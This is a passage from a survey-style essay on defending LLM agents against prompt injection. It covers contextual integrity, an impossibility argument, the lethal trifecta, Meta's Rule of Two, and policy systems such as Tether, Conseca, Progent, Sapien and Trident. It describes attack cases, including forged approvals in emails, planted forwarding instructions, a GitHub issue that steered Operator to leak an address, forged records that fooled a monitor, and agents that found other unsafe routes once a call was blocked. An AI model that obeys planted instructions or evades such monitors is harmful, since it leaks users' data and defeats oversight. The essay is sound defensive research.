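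The group also does not claim that the four properties are sufficient. They matched the attacks in 87 papers to one or more of the properties, but they leave out availability, so an assistant that ties up Alice's computer with endless fetches does not violate their definition.

### Contextual integrity

The permission graph does not specify who decides which flows belong in it. It is also coarse, because if R allows information to pass from the booking file to Dana, it allows both Alice's deposit and her account number to pass, unless each line of the file counts as a separate source. A theory of privacy that predates language-model agents makes finer distinctions between flows.

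In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) wanted to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where people are already in view. She argued that the norms of the setting in which people share information apply to that information, and that a practice violates privacy when it breaks those norms. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, Zimmer (2005) gives the example that in a medical setting it is appropriate to share details of one's physical condition but not one's salary.

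The later *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes every flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject whom the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information flows, such as consent, confidentiality, a sale or a legal requirement. A search warrant is a transmission principle, since it lets the police obtain information on a judge's authorisation. Leaving out any of the five makes the description ambiguous. When the assistant tells Dana the deposit, the sender is Alice acting through her assistant, the recipient is Dana, the subject is Alice, the type is the cost of a party, and the principle is that a friend involved in the party asked. Most people would object if only the type changed, to a bank account number.

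The theory favours established norms by default, but it also includes a test for whether a norm should survive. The test compares the interests of those affected, then ethical and political values, and then the purposes of the setting. Medical confidentiality serves the purposes of medicine, because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away. Those purposes can also favour disclosure to public health officials when a disease is spreading. Nissenbaum accepts that established norms may simply suit the powerful, and hopes the test would expose this. The default gives less guidance for AI assistants, because few people have settled expectations about what somebody else's assistant may tell them.

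Parts of the theory can be written in a form that software could check. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) expresses some of the theory's norms in formal logic, including conditions on past and future actions. These norms also take account of whom the information is about, which conventional access rules tend to neglect.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) extends the five parameters from disclosure to action. It models an action as a flow from whoever requested it, through the agent, to whoever it affects. The sender is the requester, and the recipient is whoever receives the result. The subject is anyone whose data or interests are at stake, and the type covers both the kind of tool call and any data in it. The transmission principle is the authority the user actually delegated. In the file deletion case,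 the two situations have the same type and subject but different senders and transmission principles, so the extended theory leads to the same conclusion as the four properties.

Defining security by context also gives a different explanation of how attacks work. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no command to the model, so a filter that looks for planted instructions would find nothing, but the approval may be false. Under this definition, a prompt injection supplies a false value for one of the parameters, chosen so that the action would be appropriate if the value were true. An agent could avoid the attack by ignoring every such statement, but it would then ignore genuine approvals too. Forged approvals fooled current models in most of the trials that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran.

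### Two situations the agent cannot tell apart

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian turn this into an impossibility argument. Suppose the assistant reads an email from Dana's address which claims that Alice has agreed to share the whole booking file. In one situation, Alice did agree, on the phone. In the other, there was no such call and an attacker who has got into Dana's account wrote the email. The argument needs four premises:

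1. The agent decides on the basis of what it observes. Its observation includes its history, its memory, the output of its tools and the results of any checks it has made, so some of it is verified and the rest is not.
2. There is a possible situation w⁺ in which the action is appropriate.
3. There is another situation w⁻ in which the action is inappropriate, and in which an attacker could have produced the unverified part of the observation without contradicting the verified part.
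4. The agent observes the same thing in w⁺ and w⁻.

Let p be the probability that the agent sends the file, given what it observes. The fourth premise implies that p is the same in both situations. The agent wrongly sends the file in w⁻ with probability p, and wrongly withholds it in w⁺ with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more. If the agent always acts the same way on the same observation, one of the two errors is certain. The proof holds for any way of choosing p, so a more capable model has the same limit unless it obtains different evidence.

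The theorem compares two situations but doesn't address how often each occurs. Suppose a fraction q of such claims are false and the assistant sends the file with probability p. If sending the file in error does Alice harm c, and withholding it in error does her harm d, her expected harm is qpc + (1 − q)(1 − p)d. This is linear in p, so Alice does best with an assistant that always sends or always refuses, and refusing is better when qc is greater than (1 − q)d. If one claim in a hundred is false and a leak is a thousand times as harmful as a delay, the average harm is equivalent to 0.99 delays for refusing and 10 for sending. An assistant that always refuses never falls for this trick, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. The theorem rules out an assistant that is both safe from false claims and fully responsive to true ones.

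It is also conditional on the third and fourth premises. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state plainly that they have not proved that such pairs exist in every deployment. They expect them to persist because attackers can invent an unlimited range of stories, and each method of verification covers only some of them. I find this step less convincing than the theorem,

 because a check can attach to the action instead of the story. If the assistant asks Alice before it sends an attachment to anyone, it does not have to judge the story at all. The price is her attention and some of the assistant's independence, and the paper's claim is about fully autonomous agents.

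Sometimes a monitor lacks evidence because its designer did not supply it. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) separately proves the same limit for guardrails that see only the task, the records an agent retrieved and its proposed reply. If two situations require different decisions only because of a policy that the guardrail never receives, no fixed rule can decide both correctly. This problem arises without an attacker, and the remedy is to give the guardrail the policy.

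Outside verification weakens the argument by making the two observations differ. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) describes a proof that ties a permission to a single principal, request, context and policy. Without the tie to the request, a valid proof could authorise an action that nobody intended. *aiAuthZ* (2026) moves the check to a gateway on a separate machine, which evaluates the caller and the action without reading the surrounding text. In one experiment, five models read logs of about 500 to 48,000 tokens, with a data-leak instruction placed in the middle. They attempted the leak 12 times, and the gateway blocked every attempt.

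A gateway that checks only the caller and the action would still treat the two file deletions alike, because the same agent makes the same call in both. To distinguish them, it needs something only the owner could have supplied, such as a signature on the request. That works well where people already record their approvals. If heads of department sign off refunds in an accounting system, the agent can check the claim in the email against that system. Alice's phone call left no such record, so the assistant would have to ask her.

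Verification helps less when the facts are not in dispute. In another example from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, the sender of an email asks the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. The agent might be able to check that the client exists and has been waiting. Whether it may then reply without the user's permission depends on the norm, which the theorem takes as given.

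## Why rules for each tool do not add up to a policy for the agent

The simplest way to specify what an agent may do is to set each of its tools to deny, allow, or ask the principal first. Alice might set her assistant to ask before it sends mail, but allow it to read mail, read files and fetch web pages freely. These settings are easy to understand, and a monitor can apply them without knowing what Alice wanted or what the assistant has already read. But because they don't take that information into account, they can't stop some leaks.

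### The number of combinations

With three settings for each tool, Alice's four tools have 3⁴ = 81 configurations, few enough to write out. Twenty tools have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, configurations, and a reviewer who checked one every second would need 110 years. Twenty tools also form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Ten calls to these tools can occur in 20¹⁰ sequences, about ten trillion, not counting the arguments of each call.

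There are too many configurations to test such an agent by trying every case, but that doesn't rule out writing a policy for it, because one rule can cover many configurations. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and engineers trust it without trying them all. Schneider's rule against sending a message after reading a file fits in one sentence, needs one bit of memory and applies to runs of any length. The number of configurations matters for writing a policy only if no short rule separates the runs Alice would accept from the ones she would not.

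### How acceptable tools combine into a leak

Settings for single tools cannot provide such a rule. They allow a run without asking exactly when they allow every call in it without asking. If they allow reading the booking file and fetching a web page, they also allow the first followed by the second. To prevent that sequence, Alice has to block one of the two calls or confirm it every time.

She has good reasons to allow both, and to let the assistant read mail from outside. But those three tools are enough for the email attack Dongol describes, even if the assistant has to ask before sending mail.

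A strict enough rule on one call can still stop the leak. The monitor could allow fetches only from a list of websites Alice has approved, which would not include the attacker's server. But then the assistant could not look up a hall Alice had never heard of, and the list would also have to exclude any site where strangers can read what visitors submit.

Attackers can build such combinations deliberately. *STAC* (2025) collects 483 chains of tool calls in which every step before the last is harmless by itself, and reports an average attack success rate above 90%. Blocking bad calls one by one can also leave an agent free to try something else. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies, including one of agents that handle transactions, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their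 tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, so the figure may be quite different elsewhere.

### Three labels in place of twenty tools

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposed a test that ignores how many tools there are. An agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Any tool that can make a web request counts as a way to communicate, even if it only loads an image. Alice's tools have these properties, assuming that she wrote all the files herself:

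| Tool | Untrusted content | Private data | External communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read files | No | Yes | No |
| Fetch web pages | Yes | No | Yes |
| Send mail | No | No | Yes |

Of the 16 sets of tools that Alice could switch on, eight combine all three properties. These are every set of three or more tools and three of the six pairs: reading and sending mail, reading mail and fetching pages, and reading files and fetching pages. The errand about the hall used all four tools, so Alice cannot switch off enough tools to avoid the danger and still get the errand done.

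A single tool can be enough to expose private data. Willison cites a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read problem reports filed by strangers, read private code and propose changes in a way that exposed that code. Vendors had promptly fixed almost all the attacks he lists, usually by blocking the way data could leave their own product. But the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to agents, encourages users to combine tools from different sources, and no single vendor can then block every way out.

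The three labels answer the counting argument, because they sort any number of tools into 2³ = 8 classes. Write the labels of tool t as ℓ(t), in the order of the table, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Reading mail is then 110 and fetching pages is 101. After calls to tools t₁ to tₙ, the monitor holds

s = ℓ(t₁) ∨ ℓ(t₂) ∨ … ∨ ℓ(tₙ)

where ∨ gives a 1 wherever either side has one. Before the next call, to tool t, the monitor computes s ∨ ℓ(t) and asks Alice if the result is 111. This policy covers all ten trillion sequences with three bits of memory. In the errand about the hall, reading Dana's email takes s to 110 and opening the booking file leaves it there. Fetching the hall's page would make it 111, so the monitor asks Alice, and it asks again before the reply.

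### The Rule of Two and its critics

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns similar labels into a rule for developers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

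An agent changes state when it alters something outside itself, for example by deleting a file or placing an order. An agent that needs all three properties should not operate autonomously. It needs supervision, such as a person's approval, or another reliable check.

Meta's main example is an email assistant much like Alice's, and Meta gives three ways to stop a planted instruction from sending her inbox to an attacker. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could work without access to anything sensitive, which removes B but makes it useless for answering Dana. Or it could write only to trusted recipients, or send a message only after Alice has checked the draft, which limits C. The first option fails if an attacker gets into Dana's account. The third requires one confirmation from Alice, but it works only if the web fetch can't leak anything either.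 Meta's example travel assistant guards against such leaks by refusing web addresses that it has constructed itself. Alice's booking file already contains the hall's web address, so her assistant could fetch the page without composing an address that might include her account number.

The order of an agent's actions can also help. Meta allows an agent to browse the open internet while it has no access to private data, and then to open internal systems once it can no longer communicate. Alice's assistant could research caterers this way and then compare their prices with her budget. The approach would not work for answering Dana, because that errand ends with sending a message.

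Willison welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), because his own trifecta covers only data theft, and an injected instruction can also make an agent delete or buy things. But he objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted content and can change state may do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that do not matter for its user's security. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

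The reply preserves the rule but makes its labels harder to apply. Whether an agent has property B now depends on what its actions could affect, which a developer can't determine from a list of tools. The reply also leaves out harm to other people. One design Meta considers acceptable is a research assistant that fills in forms on arbitrary websites without access to the user's private data. An agent of that design could have submitted the false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, since the form was open to the public and the tip did not endanger the user.

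Meta does not present the rule as a complete account of security. The rule does not cover mistakes by the agent or excessive privileges, and Meta warns that a user may confirm a request without reading it. An assistant could therefore follow the rule and still archive mail that Alice only wanted listed. The errand about the hall, by contrast, used all three properties and harmed no one. The labels measure how exposed an agent is to the worst attacks, but they cannot show whether the agent exceeded its authority in a particular run.

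### Rules that use the history

A label on a payment tool is the same whether the agent pays a supplier or a thief. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much a monitor improves when its rules can also refer to earlier calls and the data in them. Runtime verification means checking the record of a program's run against a precise formula. They replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC through an existing monitoring program, without a live agent, so the results do not show how an agent would have reacted to a blocked call.

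The first five rules tested were general ones that require approval before a risky kind of action, such as deleting something, committing money or sending information out. They caught 71.8% of the STAC chains and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. They also flagged 29.3% of ordinary AgentDojo runs.

Although these formulas refer to past events, on AgentDojo they amounted to rules about a single call. Each run contains only one user message, at the start, so the user cannot approve an action after the agent proposes it, and every risky kind of action triggers a rule. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a set of keywords would have given the same results. The drawback is clearest in the banking tests, where the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also fired on 79.2% of legitimate runs, because the user had asked the agent to move money.

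In two of the banking runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions. In the other, it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an email. The final call has the same form in both, so a monitor also needs to know where the account number came from.

Kekatos and colleagues therefore wrote one rule that fires only on transfers to accounts absent from earlier records, and a similar one for email addresses. The table compares each with a rule that fires on every action of that kind.

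| Tests | Rule fires on | Successful attacks caught | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking | Transfer to an account not in earlier records | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office work | Anything sent or shared | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office work | Email to an address not in earlier records | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The banking rule that uses history removes nearly half of the false alarms and loses about an eighth of the detections. The percentages for ordinary runs come from only 25 banking runs and 46 office runs. Including recorded runs of other models, the two rules that use history removed 75 false alarms across 700 banking runs and 37 across 1,376 office runs. They could not have added any, since each fires only when the simpler rule also fires. The improvement is worth having, but the monitor would still interrupt a quarter of legitimate banking runs,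 which would annoy most customers.

Attackers can also forge the history a monitor relies on. When Kekatos and colleagues added a line of text that looked like an account record, the monitor accepted the attacker's account as known in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. They fixed this by changing the rule to accept an account only if a lookup the agent had actually made returned it. All the tested forgeries then failed, with no change in detections or false alarms. The two versions of the rule gave identical results on clean records, so a developer who tested without an attacker would have had no reason to prefer the corrected one.

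### Browsers and command shells

The labels work for Alice's assistant because each of its tools does one kind of thing, but a web browser does many. An agent that controls a browser can open a stranger's page, read Alice's bank statement and post a comment, all by clicking and typing. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) notes that such agents meet all three of Willison's conditions with only the tools for viewing and operating a page. A command shell, the text interface through which programs such as Codex control a computer, is just as broad. One command can read a file, and the next can send it to a server.

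Both tools get the label 111, so the monitor would ask Alice about every click, and she would soon stop reading the questions. Both tools fall into the same class out of eight, so the rule can't separate dangerous runs from harmless ones. To be useful, the labels have to describe something smaller than a tool, such as a particular web request or a change to a particular file.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe choosing the level of abstraction for rules as an open problem. Rules about clicks and keystrokes are brittle. For example, a rule that forbids clicking at a certain point on the screen makes little sense, because a click there may open an email on one page and delete one on another. But rules that are too abstract may give the monitor nothing definite to check.

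Naming the tool in a rule does not help much either. Meng and colleagues analyse an attack on OpenAI's browser agent Operator. A user asked the agent to investigate a problem report on GitHub, and text in the report told it to copy the user's private email address from Hacker News, a discussion site, and pass it to an attacker. Blocking the navigation tool from opening Hacker News may not prevent this. In Meng and colleagues' preliminary experiments, another browser agent reached the site anyway by using a search engine and clicking on the result.

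CELLMATE applies its rules to the requests that the browser sends to websites. Any action that changes something on a website has to reach it as a request, and a request has a more stable meaning than a click. On the code-hosting site GitLab, for example, one kind of request adds a login key to the user's account. Website developers would publish an "agent sitemap", a list that matches each request to the action it performs. A policy can then let an agent comment on GitHub reports and do nothing else there, or place Amazon orders only below a certain amount. The system blocked the attacks in the WASP tests and increased running time by 7% to 15%.

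This depends on websites publishing accurate lists, although Meng and colleagues argue that sites have an incentive to protect their users. A rule written at a better level can describe what each step does, but it still cannot cover what the steps do together. CELLMATE checks whether the policy permits each request but does not track whether data from one request ends up in another. If a task requires the agent to read a profile on one site and comment on another, the policy has to permit both, and the comment might contain the private email address.

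### One policy over named tools and over a shell

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) shows how the level of a rule affects the number of rules needed. In its example, an agent may upload a status report to an outside site but must not upload a company's inventory. The agent uploads the harmless report, copies the inventory over the report file, and then uploads the file again with the same command. The monitor should allow the first upload and deny the second.

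A rule that checks each upload by itself can't take into account whether the agent earlier copied the file from the inventory. Dogwood, a rule language from Amazon Web Services, can refer to earlier events. If the agent has a named tool for copying files, each copy event records the source and the destination, so a Dogwood rule can forbid uploading any file that the agent copied from the inventory within the past day and has not rewritten since. If the agent works through a general shell, the event is only a string of text. The rule then has to contain the exact copying command, and it does not match a differently worded command with the same effect.

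Even with named tools, the rule covers only one copy. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and copies that file over the report, the monitor needs a second rule that connects the two steps. With m different actions that can copy a file, a chain of j copies can take mʲ forms, so covering every chain of up to k copies requires

m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns. For five such actions and chains of up to four copies, that is 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 patterns, and a chain of five copies escapes them all. Here the counting argument has force, because the rule language makes the author list the combinations.

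A broader rule could forbid uploading any file written after the agent has read the inventory. This would catch chains of every length, but it would also block uploading a file copied from a public template. Tether, a system by Sistla and colleagues, instead attaches a label to each file. A copy takes its source's label, and one rule allows uploads only of files labelled public. A correct policy would deny the first two uploads in the table below and allow the third.

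| Rule | Inventory copied once | Inventory copied twice | Public template copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogwood rule for one copy, named tools | Denied | Allowed | Allowed |
| Dogwood rule for one copy, shell text | Denied only if the command matches | Allowed | Allowed |
| No upload of files written after the inventory was read | Denied | Denied | Denied |
| Labels that follow each copy (Tether) | Denied | Denied | Allowed |

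To use labels with a shell, the monitor has to find out what a command does, which is hard to predict from its text. Tether runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system and holds back its network requests. It records the command's calls to the operating system and translates them into eleven basic actions, such as read, copy and upload. If the policy allows every action the command took, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

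The translation is conservative. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having passed from the first to the second. A search through every file on the machine counts as reading the secret ones, whether or not the agent uses their contents. In tests on 1,590 ordinary runs, Tether raised 74 false alarms (4.7%), 17 of them caused by such reads. It blocked all 344 attacks in the same tests. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model reviews the agent's actions, caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the ordinary runs.

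These tests covered only runs in which Tether could trace every action, which excluded runs with background programs or database queries. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy by testing successive versions on benchmark runs. The final version had 24 rules, plus lists of files and servers that the researchers adjusted for each task. The results therefore show that a policy can separate these attacks from this ordinary work, but they are weaker evidence of how well a policy written in advance would work on a new agent. A policy of this kind also cannot stop some attacks, such as a malicious change to a program that the agent is allowed to edit.

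Labels cause a different problem for Alice's assistant. Tether labels the agent's working memory as well as files, and raises the memory's label when the agent reads something sensitive. If the booking file were labelled sensitive, opening it would make everything the assistant wrote afterwards sensitive too, and the monitor would block the reply to Dana. Relabelling the file as public would let the assistant disclose the account number as well as the deposit. Older systems of this type have an operation for deliberately lowering a label, and Sistla and colleagues say they could easily add one to Tether, but somebody has to decide when to use it. Alice needs an exception for one fact and one recipient, and only for this errand. Some systems, such as Conseca, therefore write a new policy for each task.

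## Policies written for a single task

A policy that lasts only as long as one task can include an exception for one fact and one recipient, which would make little sense as a standing rule. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of asking a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". An issue is a reported fault or a piece of planned work, with a discussion underneath. The request implies a policy that lets the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but touch nothing else on GitLab or in the user's browser session.

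People rarely work under permissions written for a single task. Companies assign permissions by role because nobody could reissue an employee's access for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and work out the permissions when the user assigns the task.

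Next, the user types "summarize issue 745 for me". The safe option is to clear the agent's context and derive a new policy, but the agent then loses everything it has learned. If the agent keeps its context, its permissions change while the prompt still contains text that strangers may have written. Christodorescu and colleagues leave open how to change permissions securely in that case. They suggest policy languages in which software can calculate how a new policy changes the agent's overall privileges.

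The problem is manageable for these two requests. Both came from the user, so a policy writer that reads only the user's messages doesn't need access to the issue. The second policy should also replace the first, since a summary doesn't need the comment box. The problem is harder if issue 745 depends on another issue. The agent then needs a permission that the user never mentioned, and the only evidence of that need is on an untrusted page.

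### Conseca

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a prototype that derives a policy from each request. Conseca extends the idea behind contextual integrity from flows of information to actions.

1. **Trusted context.** The developer chooses information that an attacker is unlikely to control. The prototype trusts the username, the date and time, the tools' documentation, email addresses and categories, and the names of files and folders, but not what the files or emails contain.
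2. **Policy writing.** A language model reads the request and the trusted context. For each tool, it writes whether the agent may use it, a test that the arguments must pass, and a reason in English.
3. **Checking.** Ordinary software compares each proposed action with the policy. If it denies an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which can try something else.

Text planted in an email can change what the agent proposes, but it never reaches the model that writes the policy and cannot alter the check. The developer still has to choose the trusted context carefully. More context allows a more precise policy, but even an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction.

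Tsai and Bagdasarian give an example in which the user wants the agent to find unread work emails and respond to the urgent ones. The policy includes these rules:

| Tool | Allowed? | Test on the arguments | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send mail | Yes | The sender contains "alice", the recipient contains "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent" | The task needs urgent replies, sent by the current user to people on the work email list |
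| Delete mail | No | None | The task involves no deletion |

The first rule is looser than its stated reason. The reason limits recipients to people on a list, but the test accepts any address that contains "@work.com". Someone who read only the reasons would therefore approve a narrower policy than the one the software applies. The rule is also too strict. A reply to a message with the subject line "Server down" would normally keep that subject line, and the software would block the reply for lacking the word "urgent".

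Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype on 20 office tasks, such as removing duplicate files and emailing a report about them. They ran each task five times under each policy.

| Policy | Tasks completed, on average | Blocked inappropriate forwarding? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Static, allows everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Static, forbids every change | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

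The zero is unsurprising because every task required the agent to change something. Conseca completed about as many tasks as the permissive policy, so the argument for using it depends on the last column. That result came from one planted email containing an instruction to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

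The test used an early prototype running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. It included only one planted email, which is little evidence about security. Even without a policy, the agent failed six tasks in most trials, including one very similar to the urgent-mail example. The test therefore can't show whether the policy in that example would have let a capable agent finish the task.

For Alice's errand, the policy writer would see Dana's address and the name of the booking file. It could allow one reply to Dana and might guess that the file was relevant. But the address of the hall's website is inside the file, so the policy writer could not name the one page that the assistant needs to fetch.

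### Widening a policy during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) allows the policy to change as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out the actions in an email titled "TODOs for the week". The first policy allows only a search for that email. The action listed in the email is to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. A language model then proposes a second policy that also allows the agent to read mail, look up the user's Slack name and post a message.

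Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. Before a new policy P′ takes effect, a solver, which is a program that decides logical formulas, checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver compares each new policy with the old one. If the new policy allows no additional calls, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval. For example, adding the Slack tools is an expansion, but limiting posts to the user's Slack name, once the agent has learned it, is a narrowing. If one of the emails then causes the policy-writing model to allow outgoing mail, the solver detects another expansion, which the user can refuse. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink or stay the same, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

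A policy that drops one permission and adds another also counts as an expansion. Suppose a new policy stops the agent from commenting on issue 745 but lets it read a linked issue. Most people would consider the new policy safer, but it still needs approval because the solver compares only which calls each policy allows, not how dangerous those calls are.

With GPT-4o, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and 1.0% against one with Progent. On ASB, another test suite, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These tests simulated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically. They therefore mainly measured how well a language model wrote policies, including after it had read planted text, and didn't test monotonic confinement, which restricts only unapproved changes. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone cut the success rate to 2.5%, and human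 review of the initial policy and every expansion cut it to zero. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

That last figure may be low because AgentDojo rarely requires a change of plan. Only 20 of its 97 user tasks depend on what the agent reads. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that adversarial tool results could cause Progent's updates to relax its constraints. *Trident* (2026) provides evidence of this. It tested several defences on ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks, nearly all of which leave part of the plan to untrusted content. With automatic approval, attacks on Progent succeeded in 7.0% to 41.8% of runs, depending on the model. Between 5.8% and 11.9% succeeded without any approval request that showed the attacker's action, so a vigilant user would not have had a clear chance to stop them.

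### Rules with blanks

A policy can also handle information that arrives late by leaving a blank in a rule and specifying in advance where the value that fills it may come from. Alice's policy could allow her assistant to fetch one page, at the web address given in her booking file. The rule would be fixed before the assistant read Dana's email, and an address in the email could not fill the blank.

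*Sapien* (2026), by Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues at Google, uses policies of this kind. Both people who wrote Conseca also worked on it. A Sapien policy describes permitted sequences of tool calls and can refer to earlier results. For example, if the user asks for a refund to whoever sent money last week, the agent must first list the transactions. It may then send money only to a sender in that list, and only in the amount received. Kekatos and colleagues have a similar rule about accounts in earlier records, but in Sapien a model writes the rule for a single request.

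To test security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker had full control of the agent and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They compared Sapien with a list of allowed tools, also written for each task. The second test suite, Toolathlon, has longer tasks, and its attacks misuse tools that the task needs.

| Tests | Attacks | Ruled out by a tool list | Ruled out by Sapien |
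|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The tool list is modelled on Conseca but doesn't check arguments, so the comparison probably understates how well Conseca itself would do. Sapien's agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without a policy. The main drawback is the time needed to write the policy, which averaged 43 to 100 seconds per task on AgentDojo, depending on the model. Alice might have been able to answer Dana herself in that time.

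*Trident* describes a system in which an administrator writes rules with blanks, and a language model selects the ones a request needs. In its main example, the user asks the agent to take care of a caterer's email, forwarded by the user's manager, that contains an invoice and some requests about a company event. One rule allows a single payment of at most $5,000 to an account in the company's vendor records. The email contains a planted line with new bank details, but these cannot fill the blank for the account because they did not come from the records. The invoice amount does come from the email, so the rule can only cap it.

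If no rule covers a call but the administrator's overall policy permits it, the system asks the user to approve that call once. It never asks a model to write a new rule in response to what the agent has read. On ReplanInject, agents with this system completed 54.2% to 74.2% of tasks under attack, compared with 33.9% to 68.7% for Progent. At most 4.8% of attacks succeeded when the user granted every request, and none did when the user refused every request that showed the attacker's call. The tests excluded the newest models, which often resist such attacks without help, so the results are better evidence of how the defences compare than of how often attacks succeed today.

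### Requests that do not set their own limits

Alice might ask her assistant to follow the instructions in her manager's email. Conseca's policy writer cannot read that email, and Tsai and Bagdasarian use almost the same request to illustrate this fundamental limit.

Let q be the request, d the email, and T(q, d) the set of calls needed to do what the email asks. A policy writer that sees only q has to write the same policy P(q) for every possible email. To let the assistant finish whatever the manager has asked for, the policy must satisfy

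P(q) ⊇ T(q, d) for every d the manager might send

With a request this open, P(q) has to allow almost everything. A policy writer who also reads d can write a narrow policy, but whoever wrote d then determines what that policy allows. *Trident* concludes that, for such requests, no policy can always distinguish the user's intent from the attacker's.

Sapien lets an email or other source determine the policy, but only when the user has explicitly delegated the choice. The initial policy allows the agent to fetch the source the user named and leaves the other rules blank. A model then writes those rules based on the source's contents. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has in effect made the source part of the request. They also argue that an attacker who can edit someone's to-do list doesn't need prompt injection, because they can add tasks to the list directly.

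That argument works for a list that only its owner can edit. But a manager's email may quote or forward other people's text, as Jane's did. The user left the choice to Jane, but it isn't clear that Jane left any of it to the caterer. Verifying that Jane sent the email would not settle this. In their security tests, Tiffany and colleagues cautiously assume that a blank allows every tool call if an attacker could have written the text it was filled from.

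Other systems instruct the policy writer to be cautious. *ToolFence* (2026) requires explicit evidence in the user's request for any tool that has side effects. *ClawGuard* (2026) tells the model to refer doubtful kinds of action to the user. The *ToolFence* rule would work for Alice's errand, because answering Dana clearly involves sending her a message. For the manager's email, it would probably block most of the work, while the *ClawGuard* rule would probably refer most of it to Alice.

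Results on ReplanInject depend heavily on what the request specifies. In 18 tasks, the request sets some limits, but which actions to take depends on the content the agent reads. Trident's agents completed only 22.0% to 41.4% of these tasks under attack. In three other tasks, the request specifies only where to look, and 13.9% to 27.8% of attacks succeeded if the user approved everything. CaMeL, which fixes its program before reading any untrusted content, blocked every attack but completed fewer than 10% of ReplanInject tasks.

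A request can also be too vague without delegating anything. If Alice says "reply to Bob" and has mail from two Bobs, Sapien allows a reply to either. One of them might be an attacker who chose the name to exploit this. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that future versions could detect the ambiguity and ask Alice which Bob she meant before writing the policy.

### Wrong policies and wrong enforcement

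A policy for one task can fail because it is the wrong policy or because the software does not enforce it. Recall that G(q) is the set of calls Alice has authorised. Let P be the set the written policy allows, and E the set the software lets through. An inference error means that P differs from G(q), and an enforcement error means that E differs from P. Suppose Alice only wants a list of messages from the hall. If the policy allows the assistant to archive them, that is an inference error. If the policy forbids archiving but the assistant archives them through a tool the monitor does not check, that is an enforcement error.

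Engineers can look for enforcement errors by comparing the software with the written policy. For example, Progent can run as a proxy, a program placed between the agent and its outside tools, but it then misses tools built into the agent. Tu and Tu (2026) note in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* that an agent may get past a check on one command by editing a file to the same effect. Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, includes Conseca as an option, off by default. Its documentation describes a language model that both generates and enforces the policies. If that is accurate, this version lacks the deterministic check that made Conseca's original design resistant to planted text.

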